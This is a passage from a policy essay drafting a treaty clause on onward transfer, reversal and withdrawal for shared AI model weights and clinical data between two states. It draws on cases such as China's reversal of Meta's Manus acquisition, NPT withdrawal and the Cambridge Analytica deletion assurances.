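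In a less certain case, CNN reported on November 11, 2025, that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean more than a month earlier. Britain had been helping the US Coast Guard find these boats so that it could stop them and arrest the crews, but in September the US military began destroying boats and killing the people on board. According to CNN's unnamed sources, Britain believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them.

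US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, and the British government would not comment on intelligence matters. The report is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, Britain was objecting to a new use of the same kind of information, much as A would object if an army began using software meant for doctors. The strikes went on, and Britain could not take back the information it had already supplied, only avoid contributing to later strikes.

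### China reverses the Manus purchase

Manus makes AI agents for tasks such as research and coding. Its founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it on December 29 of that year for about $2 billion. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services in China (Fortune, 2025).

Chinese officials opened a review, and on April 27, 2026, China's main economic planning agency announced an order that prohibited the investment and told the parties to "revoke the acquisition deal", according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The published one-sentence order gave no reasons. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests that officials were concerned about technology developed in China, data linked to China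 and the loss of skilled staff. Zhou adds that Chinese law lets the authorities restore the situation that existed before a deal, and that they look at where a business really comes from rather than where its holding company is registered.

This was a unilateral veto, since Meta, Singapore and the United States had never agreed to it. It came four months after the purchase. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, notes that Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and that investors had received their money.

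China had more power over people than over files. Gordon cites a Financial Times report that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal, reports that Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore all Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, or face penalties. Tencent and other Asian investors planned to cooperate.

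The separation began in June. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta barred its staff from using Manus tools for internal work and planned to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems. By August 12, former investors had bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The American firm Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta's purchase, did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. Meta's purchase was meant to end Chinese ownership of Manus, but Chinese ownership increased after the buyback.

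### The deletion of user data

In Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), the company announced on August 11 that it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of Meta's purchase. It carried out the plan in stages:

1. From August 11, affected users could download a backup.
2. On August 23 and 24, Manus would delete their data and close their access.
3. From August 25, they could restore the backup and carry on.

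Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* says the data that Manus might delete includes account details, subscription records, tasks, finished work and permissions to connect to other services. Manus attributed the deletion to its separation from Meta and to regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions", but eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026) notes that the company did not name the regulations. The reason may have been China's order, or privacy law elsewhere may have required the two companies to separate completely.

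The deletion was odd because affected users could upload the same data two days later. It may have satisfied a rule about who had obtained the data and on what terms. But it could not prove that Meta had kept no copy, and none of the published accounts cited here describes an outside check of Meta's systems.

### What Meta could give back

Manus announced on September 1 that it was independent again under its founding team, about eight months after Meta bought it. In October it raised more than $500 million, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). The business seems to have survived the reversal well.

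The shares and the money were the easiest parts of the deal to reverse, because lawyers can trace who owns them. Meta could also cut off access between the two companies' systems and delete any Manus code it could find. But its engineers had worked with Manus staff and technology for months, and no order can make them forget what they learned. The founders also could not recover the time they spent buying back their company.

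The case was also easier to reverse than most AI transfers would be. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that Manus doesn't build its own model and runs its agent on Western ones. Meta therefore had no Manus weights to copy. If the laboratory in A had bought a company in B and taken its weights, it could have kept running the model indefinitely after returning the shares.

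A reversal is therefore most useful for ownership, accounts and continuing services. For weights and data, it can only reduce the number of copies and make further use illegal.

### Leaving the agreement

A notice period gives the other side time to find a replacement and complain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served almost all of the notice ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. To rule out that argument, A and B should specify that a State that suspends its notice has to serve the full period again if it later decides to withdraw.

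Some duties have to continue after a State withdraws, or it could receive the weights, leave, and hand them to its army. The EU–US agreement on bank data requires six months' notice to terminate, and its safeguards, including the rules on deletion, still apply to data that the US has already received. B would want the same for its patients' records. These duties are weak if no one can check compliance, so the overseers, annual visits and dispute procedure should also continue until the last covered item is gone.

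Returning a file achieves nothing if the recipient keeps a copy, so destruction is more useful than return. But if A could force B to destroy the model just by leaving, A could threaten to shut down B's hospitals whenever it wanted a concession. B would then be as exposed as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June. The State that withdraws should therefore give up what it received, and the other State should get more time.

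| | If A leaves | If B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Biology model in B | Hospitals may use it for 24 months after the notice period | B destroys it when the notice period ends |
| Clinical dataset in A | A destroys it when the notice period ends | The laboratory may use it for 24 months after the notice period |

This arrangement would be unfair to a State that leaves because the other cheated. If the arbitrators have found a serious breach, the State that committed it should count as the one leaving.

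### Proving that something is gone

Nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted, so parties usually rely on signed statements of deletion. Facebook asked Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete Facebook user data that the firm had obtained through an outside researcher, and received assurances that the data was gone. In March 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. A false statement makes a later penalty easier to justify, but the penalty comes after somebody has used the data.

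The split keys in Clause 7 allow a better check. If a machine holds only encrypted weights, overseers from both States can watch it erase its keys and then check that it no longer runs the model. The encrypted file left on the disk is useless without a key. This is good evidence that every copy that stayed inside the system is unusable, but it would not reveal a readable copy that somebody had smuggled out. The States should keep the items' digital fingerprints so that they can recognise an unaltered copy if one turns up.

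Models trained on the dataset are harder to deal with, since deleting the records does not remove what a model has learned from them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission addressed this problem by requiring the photo company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' pictures, as well as data derived from those pictures. If the laboratory had to destroy every model it trained on B's records, it would be giving up a great deal for three years of cooperation. Clause 1 covers only models from which a tester can recover a patient's record, and the laboratory could retrain such a model without the dataset instead of giving it up.

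### The clause for A and B

The Quebec example also gives A and B a reason to tell their parliaments about the vetoes before they exchange anything. If A's parliament would reject B's veto, B should find out before it hands over its patients' records. A legislature could still change its mind later, but it would know what commitment it was breaking.

> **Clause 8. Onward transfer, reversal and withdrawal** (1) Each State must publish this agreement, except its security annexes, and obtain its parliament's approval before the first delivery. (2) Nobody may pass on a covered item unless both States approve the recipient, which must accept the same limits. The States may give two-year advance consent for hospitals named in the annex, but either State may suspend it for new hospitals during a hold. (3) If the experts under Clause 6 find that a party has passed on an item without approval, the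 other State may stop its own deliveries until the party has recovered or destroyed every copy it can trace. (4) If the arbitrators find that a State approved a delivery because of a false statement in the file, the recipient must stop new uses at once and destroy the item within 60 working days. (5) Either State may leave on 12 months' written notice. During that time nobody may make new deliveries or add recipients. A State that suspends its notice must later give a full new one. (6) By the end of the notice period, the State that leaves must destroy what it received. The other may continue its existing uses for 24 months and must then do the same. If the arbitrators have found a State in serious breach, that State counts as the one leaving. (7) To destroy an item, the recipient must erase its keys and every copy while overseers from both States watch, and a minister must sign a list of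 all copies ever made. The recipient must retrain or destroy any model from which a tester can recover a patient's record. (8) The limits on use and onward transfer, the duty of confidence, the overseers, the visits and Clause 6 continue to apply until both States confirm that no covered item remains. The ban on passing on any copy found later is permanent.
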